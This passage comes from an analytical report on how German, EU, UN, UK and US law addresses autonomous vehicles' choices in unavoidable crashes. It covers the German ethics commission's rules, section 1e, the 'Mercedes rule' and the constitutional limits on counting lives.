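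No published judgment appears to have ruled on a robotaxi's choice between two potential victims. The best-known recent verdict, Benavides v. Tesla, concerned a car with a human driver. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using the company's Autopilot assistance system had looked away from the road to find a dropped phone. The jury held Tesla one third responsible, and $200 million of the award was punitive. The verdict shows that jurors will punish a company for how it designs and describes driving software, but it does not directly address whom a car should hit.

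The European Union has changed its rules more thoroughly. Directive 2024/2853 on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. Injured people have to prove a defect, their damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules would make it harder for a company to keep the moral choices in its code secret.

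A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive has no rule for situations where every path endangers someone, and it is unclear what safety each person can then expect. The directive gives manufacturers a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. A company that follows a crash rule set by statute may therefore not have to defend that rule in court, as it would if it had chosen the rule itself.

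## What did Germany write into law, and what did it leave open?

A manufacturer can cite a statutory crash rule in its defense only where a legislature has written one. Germany's legislature did so in an act on autonomous driving, which Kirchmair describes as the first law anywhere to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. The act grew out of ethical rules that an official commission had published four years earlier, so one can check which of those rules became law.

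### The commission's rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a 14-member commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC, the chairman of the consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf led the working group on unavoidable harm. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules, four of which matter most for crash dilemmas.

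Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations" and sets the goal of reducing harm to zero. It lets the state license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers.

Rule 7 gives human life priority when harm is unavoidable. Engineers must program the car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission's members knew that the rule could have bad results, for example if a car spared a pedestrian by ramming a road tanker and caused an oil spill, or knocked out a city's power supply. They adopted it anyway because engineers could build it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. That is a sensible way to choose a rule, but the commission did not use it for the harder question of whether the number of people at risk should count.

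Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, which are decisions between one human life and another. The commission thought these depended too much on the situation for anyone to standardise them or program them in a way that was "ethically unquestionable". A court can conclude afterwards that a driver who killed one person to save several acted unlawfully but without guilt, as Welzel concluded about his railway official. The commission saw no way to write such a judgment into an instruction in advance. It wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons of real crashes instead.

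Under Rule 9, cars must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and nobody may offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The rule also states that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

The ban on offsetting is hard to reconcile with the permission to reduce the number of injuries. To injure fewer people, a car will sometimes have to hit one person rather than two, which looks very much like offsetting.

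### Where the members disagreed

The commission changes direction several times within a page when it explains Rule 9. It begins with the Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft, which forbids sacrificing innocent people to save others. It then says that programming is different, because nobody yet knows who will be hit. Minimising the number of victims could therefore be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be.

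In the next paragraph, the members declined to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and they classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. In the paragraph after that, they allowed that a different answer may be right when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many can survive. They said they had not reached a consensus on this point and asked for further studies.

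One way to make the passage consistent is to read it as letting a car minimise deaths among people already in danger but forbidding it to endanger anyone new. Suppose a car's brakes fail and three people are standing in its lane. The car may steer to hit one of them and miss the other two, but it may not mount the pavement and kill a fourth person. This reading works less well at a fork with three people on one branch and one on the other, because an autonomous car has no natural course and it is therefore unclear whom it was already endangering. Kirchmair reads the commission more permissively and thinks it might allow a car to turn away from three people and hit one or two others instead.

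The Ethics Commission was also uneasy about settling such cases by law. Its members imagined a car on a hillside road that can either go over the cliff or drive towards several children playing ahead. A human driver would decide whether to accept the risk of dying. In an automated car, somebody else has decided in advance, and the commission feared a paternalistic state that prescribed the "correct" sacrifice. The fear is understandable, but a passenger in a driverless car has no such choice to protect, and the manufacturer will decide if the state does not.

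Two of the commission's statements also conflict in the hillside case. It held that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others, so the car need not go over the cliff. But Rule 9 forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who do not, which seems to protect the children. The commission did not say in its report which statement prevails, or whether children playing on a road count as uninvolved in creating the risk.

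If every killing by an automated car is a wrong, manufacturers need to know whether they will be liable for it. The commission compared the car to an airbag. A death caused by an airbag that inflates badly is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to reduce the risk. The comparison fits a sensor failure well but not a crash dilemma, because no engineer designs an airbag to injure one person rather than another.

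### From the rules to the statute

The government moved quickly at first. *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that it adopted an action plan to implement the rules on 23 August 2017, about two months after the commission reported. The act itself followed in July 2021. It added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, and paragraph 2, number 2 of that section requires every autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system with three properties:

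- (a) Its design must serve to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. A legal interest is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property.
- (c) If it cannot avoid harming one human life or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

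The ban on weighing personal characteristics settles several of the questions posed to the public in the Moral Machine experiment. A German car may not spare someone for being a child or a doctor. The ban applies whether or not cameras can recognise these characteristics. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, states the general principle that law has primacy over technology, so a legal norm binds a self-driving car whatever the state of engineering. This answers the worry that a rule might be tolerable only while sensors are poor.

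The ban applies only once harm to human life is unavoidable, so it does not stop engineers from making a car more cautious around children. In Santa Monica, that caution would have been more useful than a crash rule.

A planner might be influenced by the number of people on each path or by fault, such as crossing against a red light, but neither is a personal characteristic. A cyclist's helmet is a borderline case, since Rule 9 listed age, sex and constitution, and a helmet is none of these. A company whose cars aimed at the cyclist with the helmet would probably fail to justify this to the public, but the wording of the act does not clearly prohibit it.

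### What the decree added

On 24 June 2022 the federal transport ministry issued a decree on the approval and operation of autonomous vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022). Under the decree, a manufacturer needs an operating permit from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal vehicle licensing authority, which grants one only if the car meets the three requirements of section 1e.

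The decree turns those requirements into a sequence of steps. The car must detect other road users, uninvolved third parties, animals and objects. It must then weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected, using the priorities in section 1e, and predict how everything around it will move, for which it may assume that other vehicles brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Finally, it must carry out a manoeuvre that fits the result, such as braking or swerving.

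This resembles the work of any motion planner, but the decree gives no weights. It also requires the car to avoid a collision only if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering its occupants or anybody else. In a crash dilemma the car can do neither, so this duty does not apply.

The licensing authority can check all this by demanding access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms. Few courts in a damages case would see as much of the cost function. The authority must also withdraw the permit of vehicles that no longer meet section 1e.

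### The Mercedes rule

The decree's best-known clause has no counterpart among the commission's 20 rules. It applies when the car can protect its occupants' lives from a collision only by endangering other people's lives. The protection of other road users and uninvolved third parties must then not rank below that of the occupants.

Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" and describes it as a response to the Mercedes manager's remark about putting occupants first, made in October 2016, only weeks after the commission's first meeting. Almost six years later the ministry made such a policy unlawful. The rule is one of the few precise crash rules in force, whereas the commission's sentence about offsetting victims never became law.

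The clause does not put people outside the car above its occupants. Kirchmair cites two German lawyers, Jutta Stender-Vorwachs and Hans Steege, who hold that a statute putting the lives of pedestrians or cyclists above the occupant's would violate human dignity. If they are right, German law leaves only one setting on the ethical knob, the one that favours neither side, because the decree forbids any setting that favours the passenger and the constitution rules out a law requiring one that favours other people.

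In the worked crash, braking gives the pedestrian a 50 percent risk of death, and steering into the wall gives the passenger a 40 percent risk. If one company multiplies the passenger's risk by 1.5, steering into the wall scores 0.60 against 0.50 for braking, so the car brakes and hits the pedestrian. That company breaks the clause. A second company programs its cars always to brake in lane because other drivers can predict it. Its car hits the same pedestrian, but the company can argue that it never ranked the passenger above anyone. The licensing authority could still ask whether such a car weighs risks as the decree requires.

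The clause forbids a reason for choosing a path but does not forbid any particular path, so an investigator who saw only the crash could not tell the two companies apart. Enforcing the clause depends on reading the software.

### Which rules became law

| Rule | Source | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce harm until there is none | Rule 2 | Law since 2021, as a duty to avoid and reduce harm |
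| License automated cars only if they do less harm than human drivers | Rule 2 | Weaker version: authorities may approve an operating area only if the cars add no considerable danger to that of ordinary local traffic |
| Put human life before property and animals | Rule 7 | Law since 2021 |
| Do not standardise genuine dilemmas | Rule 8 | No provision, although the legislature's silence is consistent with it |
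| Do not distinguish by personal features | Rule 9 | Law since 2021 |
| Do not offset victims against one another | Rule 9 | Not law |
| Reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable | Rule 9 | The act neither orders nor forbids it |
| Do not sacrifice uninvolved people | Rule 9 | Not law as such, but they may not rank below the occupants |
| Do not rank people outside the car below its occupants | None | Law since 2022 |

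Parliament turned the uncontroversial rules into law and left out the ones the commission disagreed on. Kirchmair suspects that this disagreement was the reason, and also cites German history and the Kantian tradition. A government that wanted to pass a technology law before an election had little to gain from a debate about killing one person to save two.

The legislature has since passed a fifth amendment of the Road Traffic Act, but it has not returned to this question. The lower house passed the amendment on 26 March 2026 and the upper house approved it on 8 May, as the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) records. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes* (2026) gives aims that include digital vehicle papers, digital parking checks and easier data exchange between authorities. The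 May 2026 version of the decree still contains the Mercedes rule and still refers manufacturers to the three requirements of section 1e.

These rules have had little to apply to. On 27 April 2026, the licensing authority told the German parliament's research service that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for Level 4, which needs no human fallback (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). Volkswagen and Mercedes were aiming to put robotaxis into service there that year.

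Test vehicles were already driving in many German cities, but the crash rules do not necessarily bind them, because the decree lets the licensing authority exempt them from section 1e and from most of the decree itself. Cars at Level 3, in which the driver must take over when asked, also fall outside section 1e. The research service's list of what the act requires of these cars does not mention crash dilemmas, although Kirchmair points out that dilemmas can arise with driver assistance too. Germany therefore had no experience by that spring of how its crash rules work in a licensed Level 4 car, despite its lead in legislation.

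### Why the 2006 judgment matters

The act does not specify whether a car that must hit either one person or five should hit the one. The phrase "avoid and reduce harm" could mean that it should, since one death is less harm than five. It could also be a general design goal unrelated to choosing victims. A future parliament that required cars to save the greater number would have to satisfy the Constitutional Court.

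After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that let the air force shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers meant to use it as a weapon against people and nothing else could stop them. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void. It held that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this way, and that the power violated human dignity, which is the ground relevant to crash decisions.

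Article 1 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable. Following an idea of Kant's, German courts take this to mean that the state may never treat a person merely as an object. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane cannot influence what happens to them. In the court's view, a state that kills them to save others uses them as a means of rescue and unilaterally disposes of their lives. The court held that this was so even if they would probably die within minutes, because the constitution protects human life regardless of how long it will last. The state also could not appeal to its duty to protect people on the ground, since it may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means.

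The court saw no violation of dignity or of the right to life in shooting down a plane with only hijackers on board, because they bear responsibility for the danger. It struck down the power in that case too, but only because of the constitution's limits on the armed forces. It left open how a criminal court should treat a pilot who shot down an airliner full of passengers despite the ban. Such a pilot might be excused, as many scholars would excuse Welzel's official. The judgment concerned what the state may authorise in advance, and a crash statute would also authorise conduct in advance.

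According to Kirchmair, Hilgendorf traces the distrust of counting lives to older court decisions about the murder of mentally ill patients under the Nazis. After the war, some doctors argued that they had handed over a number of patients to save the rest, and the courts refused to call this justified. Given this history, German lawyers do not accept counting lives just because it would save more people.

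Dignity also differs from other constitutional rights because courts do not balance it against competing interests and the Basic Law forbids amending the principle. Saving more lives therefore cannot justify a violation, and even a unanimous parliament could not create an exception. If saving the greater number violates dignity, the strong support for that choice in surveys makes no legal difference.

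### Before anyone knows who will be hit

The main reply comes from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who argue that a rule that lowers everyone's risk beforehand is also in the interest of the person it eventually harms. Nida-Rümelin addressed the commission as an outside expert, and the commission adopted the argument on the condition that the rule lowers everyone's risk equally.

That condition is very demanding. Suppose every dilemma puts two people on one path and one on the other, and either path is equally likely to be straight ahead. If cars always stay on course, anyone in a dilemma has a 50 percent chance of being hit. If cars always spare the pair, the average chance falls to 33 percent. But someone who is the lone person in one dilemma out of five has a 20 percent chance of being hit, while someone who is alone in four out of five has an 80 percent chance, so the rule fails the commission's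 test even though it saves lives overall.

A legislature could reasonably require less, for instance that a rule lower most people's risk considerably and raise nobody's by much. Compulsory vaccination, the commission's own example, does not help everyone equally either, because the danger from the disease and from the vaccine varies between people. But an injection that harms someone was also meant to protect that person from the disease, whereas a car's turn towards a lone pedestrian does nothing for that pedestrian. Defenders of the rule have to say that the pedestrian benefited earlier, because the rule lowered their risk when they were walking with a friend.

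### Hilgendorf's gradation

Hilgendorf had taken a different approach in 2015, before the commission existed. He agreed that saving many people cannot justify killing an innocent one, but he argued for a "gradation in injustice" (Kirchmair's translation), in which killing two people is a greater wrong than killing one. In his view, when every option is wrong, people have a moral and legal duty to keep deaths as low as possible.

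This view is attractive because it does not make the victim's death lawful. The victim still counts as wronged, and presumably keeps a claim to compensation, while the engineer still has an instruction to follow.

It also fits autonomous cars better than it fits Welzel's official, who could have done nothing and killed nobody. A car that can no longer stop will hit someone whichever way it goes, so its programmers are like Foot's tram driver, who faces two conflicting duties not to kill. If both paths kill someone, it is natural to say that the law should prefer the one that kills fewer people.

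The difficulty is in writing the statute. A court can describe one act as a lesser wrong than another, but a parliament can hardly order companies to commit the lesser wrong and still call it unlawful, because an engineer who programmed a car to comply would also be breaking the law. Parliament could instead order manufacturers to keep deaths as low as possible without declaring any particular death justified, but a court would probably notice that this order has the same effect.

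Hilgendorf also suspected that the official doctrine, which holds that one life weighs as much as any number of others, may last only as long as such decisions remain "textbook fictions".

### The argument from the right to life

Kirchmair starts from a different text, Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. It forbids states to kill people intentionally, with narrow exceptions. The European Court of Human Rights has also read into it a positive duty for states to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers they know or ought to know about, including those created by private activities such as road traffic. States need not ban road traffic, but they must regulate it, for example by limiting drivers' blood alcohol.

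From this duty Kirchmair concludes that the state must also regulate how autonomous cars crash, because engineers can now influence the outcome. He then goes through the possible rules and finds that every one of them affects somebody's right to life:

| What the state does | Consequence for the right to life |
|---|---|
| Orders cars to save the greater number | The state shares responsibility for the deaths of the smaller group |
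| Forbids this | The larger group dies although a car could have saved it |
| Orders cars to stay on course | The larger group dies whenever it is straight ahead |
| Orders a random choice | More people die in total than under a rule of saving the greater number |
| Makes no rule | Private companies decide |

Leaving the question open, as the German act does, therefore also needs a justification. The table shows that not deciding isn't blameless, though lawyers who reject offsetting tend to treat it that way. This point is the most valuable part of Kirchmair's argument, and it holds even for readers who dislike the conclusion.

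The next step is weaker. Article 2 permits the state to use lethal force only to defend someone against unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot. Kirchmair concedes that none of these covers a crash dilemma. He looks for support in Finogenov and others v. Russia (2011), in which Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre to disable hostage-takers, and more than 120 hostages died. The court accepted the use of gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it, although it found that the authorities had planned the rescue badly. Chances of survival therefore matter under Article 2. But the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered, as Kirchmair admits, while turning a car towards a bystander is not meant to save the bystander.

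His further claim that the law already distinguishes between one death and many has mixed support. International humanitarian law tolerates civilian deaths in an attack if they are proportionate to the military advantage, so lawyers sometimes count victims. His comparison between murder and genocide is weaker evidence, because genocide is defined by the intent to destroy a group, not by the number killed.

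Other lawyers read Article 2 the opposite way. The Austrian scholar Iris Eisenberger argues that it forbids an algorithm that chooses the path on which the fewest people die, and that such an algorithm would also violate human dignity in Austria. Kirchmair answers that neither the convention nor the Austrian constitution explicitly guarantees dignity as the German one does. He concludes that Article 2 "neither prohibits nor prescribes" saving the greater number, and that only a ruling from the European court will settle the question. He also thinks the duty to protect life may well favour the larger group, even when death is almost certain for the smaller one.

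Kirchmair's argument helps legislatures outside Germany more than the German one, because a German statute must satisfy the Basic Law even if the convention leaves states free to choose. His argument would override the German objection only if Article 2 required cars to save the greater number, and he does not quite claim that it does.

### Is it like shooting down an airliner?

The legal position in Germany therefore depends almost entirely on whether the 2006 judgment covers cars. Kirchmair thinks it does not, because a crash rule usually compares probabilities of avoiding harm rather than lives. An air force pilot who shoots down a plane kills everyone on board, whereas a car that steers towards someone may miss them or hit them at a speed they survive.

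If one path gives two people a 10 percent risk of death each and the other gives one person a 15 percent risk, the expected deaths are 0.20 and 0.15. A car that takes the second path has hardly "killed" anybody in the sense that concerned the court, and drivers make similar trade-offs whenever they give a cyclist more room at the expense of oncoming traffic. A constitutional ban that covered such choices would make driving impossible. It would also make the Munich planner unlawful, because the planner adds up and averages the risks of everyone nearby.

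If all three risks are six times as high, the pair face 60 percent each and the lone person 90 percent. Hitting the lone person still carries the lower total risk, but the claim that the car merely compares probabilities sounds like an evasion. The calculation does not show when imposing a risk becomes killing.

Repetition causes a similar problem. At the invented rate of 3,300 dilemmas a year, the low risks in the first example would produce about 660 deaths if cars always endangered the pair and 495 if they always endangered the lone person. A parliament that ordered the second rule would know fairly precisely how many people it was condemning, though not which ones. But parliaments know this about speed limits too, and hardly anyone thinks that a limit of 50 rather than 30 km/h treats its victims as objects. The crash rule falls between the two cases.

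| | Speed limit | Rule to save the greater number | Shooting down an airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the victims known when parliament passes the law? | No | No | No |
| Are they identifiable when someone applies it? | No | Yes, as people in the car's path | Yes |
| How likely is each to die? | Very unlikely | Anything from unlikely to almost certain | Certain |
| Would they have lived otherwise? | Usually | Often | Probably not |
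| Did they benefit from the law beforehand? | Yes | Most of them | Hardly |

The first row weakens the argument from ignorance more than its supporters acknowledge. The Aviation Security Act was also a general rule, passed before anybody knew which passengers it would affect, and the court still struck it down. Kirchmair's best answer is that road users, unlike airline passengers and people in a stadium, form a community of shared danger, in which everyone runs similar risks and gains from the same rules. He notes that Hilgendorf denies this, despite wanting to minimise deaths. Whether road users form such a community is probably a matter of degree, since almost everyone walks, cycles or rides in cars at some time, but in very different proportions.

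In another respect, the car's victim has a better claim than the airline passengers did. The court protected the passengers even though they were almost certainly going to die, whereas a pedestrian in the car's other possible path may be in no danger until the car turns. So the judgment cannot be dismissed as irrelevant simply because road traffic is less dramatic than terrorism.

Comparing small or moderate risks in traffic differs from shooting down an airliner, so a statute that told cars to minimise total risk in such cases would have a good chance of surviving in the Constitutional Court. The difference shrinks the more certain the victim's death is and the safer the victim was beforehand. Driving onto a pavement and almost certainly killing a bystander to save two people on the road comes close to what the court forbade.

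Parliament could write that distinction into section 1e by allowing cars to add up risks but forbidding them to steer at someone who was otherwise safe and would almost certainly be killed. It would have to put a number on "almost certainly", which legislators will dislike doing. Until the section is amended, one manufacturer can program its cars to count every life in a group while another programs its cars to count any group as one person, and the licensing authority has no clear legal text for refusing either a permit.

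## What do European, UN and other national rules require?

In August 2022, six weeks after Germany issued its decree, the European Union adopted two crash rules that closely match Germany's. They are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets conditions for type approval, the official certification a vehicle model or system needs before anyone may sell it. The regulation applies directly in every member state and covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking without a driver.

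### What the EU requires in an emergency

In ordinary driving, the automated driving system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. It must also anticipate danger, including from pedestrians and cyclists hidden behind an obstruction. Under that duty, a European authority could ask whether a car in a collision like Waymo's in Santa Monica was going slowly enough.

Four further clauses apply in an emergency:

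- The car must detect a risk of collision and brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to its occupants and other road users.
- If a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics.
- The protection of people outside the car may not rank below the protection of people inside it.
- The car's strategy "should" take the vulnerability of the road users involved into account.

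In the worked crash, the car can brake and probably hit a pedestrian, swerve into an oncoming car, or steer into a wall. The third clause rules out occupant priority, so the car may not hit the pedestrian to spare its passenger. The first clause does not decide between the other two rules, because "minimise risks" could mean either the lowest total risk or the lowest risk for the worst-off person. The first reading selects the wall, with 0.40 expected deaths, and the second selects the oncoming lane, where nobody's risk exceeds 0.30. A company could defend either reading to an approval authority. The regulation also has no rule on whether five people count for more than one.

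The second and fourth clauses can conflict. A pedestrian is more vulnerable than a driver, but an 80-year-old pedestrian is also more vulnerable than a 25-year-old, and age is a personal characteristic. The natural way to reconcile the clauses is to let engineers consider the type of road user but not individual traits.

Wheelchair users are a hard case for that reading. The regulation lists them with cyclists and pedestrians among the road users a car must detect, but using a wheelchair usually reflects a disability. A car may surely give them more room in ordinary driving, as it may with children under the German act. It is less clear whether the planner may favour them over another pedestrian in the last half second before a crash.

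Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data, the record of carefully driven ordinary vehicles and the state of technology. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a comparable vehicle with a human driver. "Overall" covers occupants and everyone else together, so the definition does not limit how a manufacturer divides the risk between them.

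The car must record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, any collision it detects, and the software version in use. It does not have to record the paths that the planner rejected. An investigator could therefore establish that the car swerved, but would need the manufacturer's logs to find out whom it swerved to avoid.

The Commission adopted these clauses in line with the opinion of a technical committee on motor vehicles. In Germany, parliament debated and passed the ban on weighing personal characteristics. The EU version applies to far more people, though few of them know which body approved it.

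### The experts who would not prescribe an answer

Two years before the regulation, an independent expert group advised the Commission on this subject. Its members included Bonnefon, who had run the surveys on the social dilemma, and Santoni de Sio, who had drawn rules for cars from the law of necessity. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), made 20 recommendations.

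The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, so it proposed judging the car's behaviour throughout the drive. In its view, a car that continuously spreads risk in a way that improves safety and treats different kinds of road users more equally would also act ethically in a dilemma, if its choice there followed from the same principles. The group also wanted cars to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where necessary to give them the same protection as other road users. It called for the public to help work out the principles and did not supply a formula.

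This approach is useful because it directs attention to the cost function that governs the whole drive. But two companies that both say they spread risk fairly may still choose different weights, so that one car steers into the wall and the other into the oncoming lane. Under the recommendation, the disagreement is about how a car should handle risk throughout the drive, rather than only in the last second. That disagreement affects more people and is probably easier to discuss calmly.

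The later regulation follows the expert group's position on vulnerable road users and goes further by banning the use of personal characteristics. It came from a technical committee rather than the broad public discussion that the experts had in mind. The ban would probably have survived such a discussion, because many people in surveys chose equal treatment when they had that option.

### A rule that prevents the dilemma

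The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the emergency clauses unchanged. It redefines some terms, adjusts the test rules and adds an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own space in a car park. It is also a step towards letting manufacturers sell cars with this feature in unlimited numbers. Since 2022, special approval for driverless models had allowed only 1,500 registrations a year for each type.

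The new annex's crash rule is stricter than any in the older text. A self-parking car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that are in its path, cross its path or cut in. It may never exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower limit where the car park requires one.

A manufacturer can comply only by choosing a speed low enough for the car to always stop in time, which also means the car never has to choose between victims. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes instantly and as hard as the one on the city street in the first example needs 4.3 metres to stop. If a child could step out from behind a pillar two metres ahead, the car must go no faster than about 20 km/h.

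The same rule would slow traffic much more on ordinary roads. The car on the city street could have stopped for the pedestrian if it had been doing 25 mph instead of 30. But to rule out every such collision, a manufacturer would have to assume that someone might appear two metres ahead of the car beside any row of parked vehicles. Regulators accept the resulting low speeds in car parks but not on streets, where they reasonably accept some collisions to keep traffic moving.

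### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted twice because countries belong to two separate agreements on vehicle rules, dating from 1958 and 1998, and it added the same requirements to both. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and includes the United States, Canada and China.

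Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in December 2026 and could enter into force at the end of January 2027. Under a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which does not fit this procedure. The vote in June was enough to establish the global technical regulation, but it binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it in national law.

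Both regulations depend on the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer might claim that its car responds safely to pedestrians who step out between parked vans. It would argue that the car slows near parked vehicles and brakes within a set time, and support this with simulations, track tests and road trials. The authority reviews the case, audits the company's safety management and may run its own tests. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report dangerous events.

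The regulations set few fixed pass marks. A co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. This comes from the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) accepted the draft's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", as a starting point, but warned NHTSA that the benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria. It added that without independent review, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough.

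A safety case built on total risk would also show little about how the manufacturer had divided that risk among road users. An authority that looked only at the totals from the Munich simulations would have little reason to prefer the planner that combined moral principles to the selfish one, which did more than twice as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

### "Shall not cause a collision"

Two clauses in the UN rules deal directly with crashes. In the early 2026 draft, as quoted by Sidley, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Neither clause ranks people, mentions personal characteristics or compares occupants with people outside the vehicle.

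The June vote is unlikely to have added a rule on choosing between people. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the changes between the copy circulated in April and the final version were mostly editorial, apart from amendments on data recording and on what the system does when it can no longer drive normally.

The first clause may still influence the choice, because it depends on who causes the crash. Suppose the pedestrian in the worked crash stepped out without warning. If the car brakes in its lane and hits the pedestrian, the manufacturer can argue that the pedestrian caused the collision. If the car swerves into the oncoming lane or the wall, its own driving is clearly the cause. Read literally, the clause favours braking over steering into the wall, even though the expected number of deaths is higher with braking.

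The second clause does not clearly correct this, since "its severity" refers to the collision that the car cannot avoid. Slowing down before hitting the pedestrian makes that collision less severe, whereas steering into a wall causes a different collision instead.

This is only one possible reading, and no authority seems to have ruled on it, but a proposal for the official guidance is consistent with it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* records a suggestion to stop using a collision as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are not the system's fault and others are unavoidable, such as those with road users who appear suddenly. The point is fair, since otherwise a manufacturer would be in breach even when a pedestrian ran into the side of its stationary robotaxi. But the change would give companies a reason to let cars hit whoever appears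 in front of them, because authorities may forgive that collision more readily than a swerve into someone else.

The forum's experts have already begun revising the rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September 2026 that identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them. A Japanese paper raises the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, making it hard for authorities to tell why a car acted as it did. Both problems would make any rule the forum wrote on crash decisions hard to enforce.

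Mutual recognition could also weaken the EU's rules. A car approved under Regulation No. 185 may be sold in other countries in the 1958 agreement without further checks. If the EU accepted these approvals in place of its own, authorities would no longer check compliance with the ban on weighting by personal characteristics unless the Commission kept it as a separate condition.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

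The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials must use when they assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Ministers must write the principles so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and so that road safety in Great Britain improves overall. The "careful and competent" standard resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law.

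The Act has no rule about unavoidable crashes. It sets a level of safety that a fleet could reach while consistently favouring its passengers in the rare cases where someone must be hurt.

A UK minister could still fill the gap more easily than ministers in most other countries. The Act leaves the content of the principles open, so the statement could ban favouring occupants or using personal characteristics without a new Act. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, considered "how safe is safe enough?" a political question for ministers. Who should bear the remaining risk is also a political question for them.

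The government asked for evidence on the principles in summer 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The UN rules should help with the technical side of approval. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects their uniform approach to safety, approval and data recording to open the way for automated vehicles in the UK.

### How ethics left American policy

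The United States came close to a national policy on crash dilemmas in 2016. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* made ethical considerations one of 15 points that developers were to address in a letter to the agency. It observed that safety, mobility and obeying the law can conflict, as when a car must cross a double line to pass a badly parked vehicle. The safety of one car's occupants can also conflict with that of another's. NHTSA wanted companies to develop their solutions openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

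The policy was voluntary and lasted a year. In September 2017 NHTSA replaced it with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, whose 12 points did not include ethics. The agency described ethics as a matter for further discussion and research.

NHTSA is updating its guidance again. In July 2026 it invited comments on a list of possible chapters. The list, as reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the safety case, behaviour after a crash, remote assistance, work zones and accessible design, but not ethics. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so critics have time to ask for a chapter on ethics.

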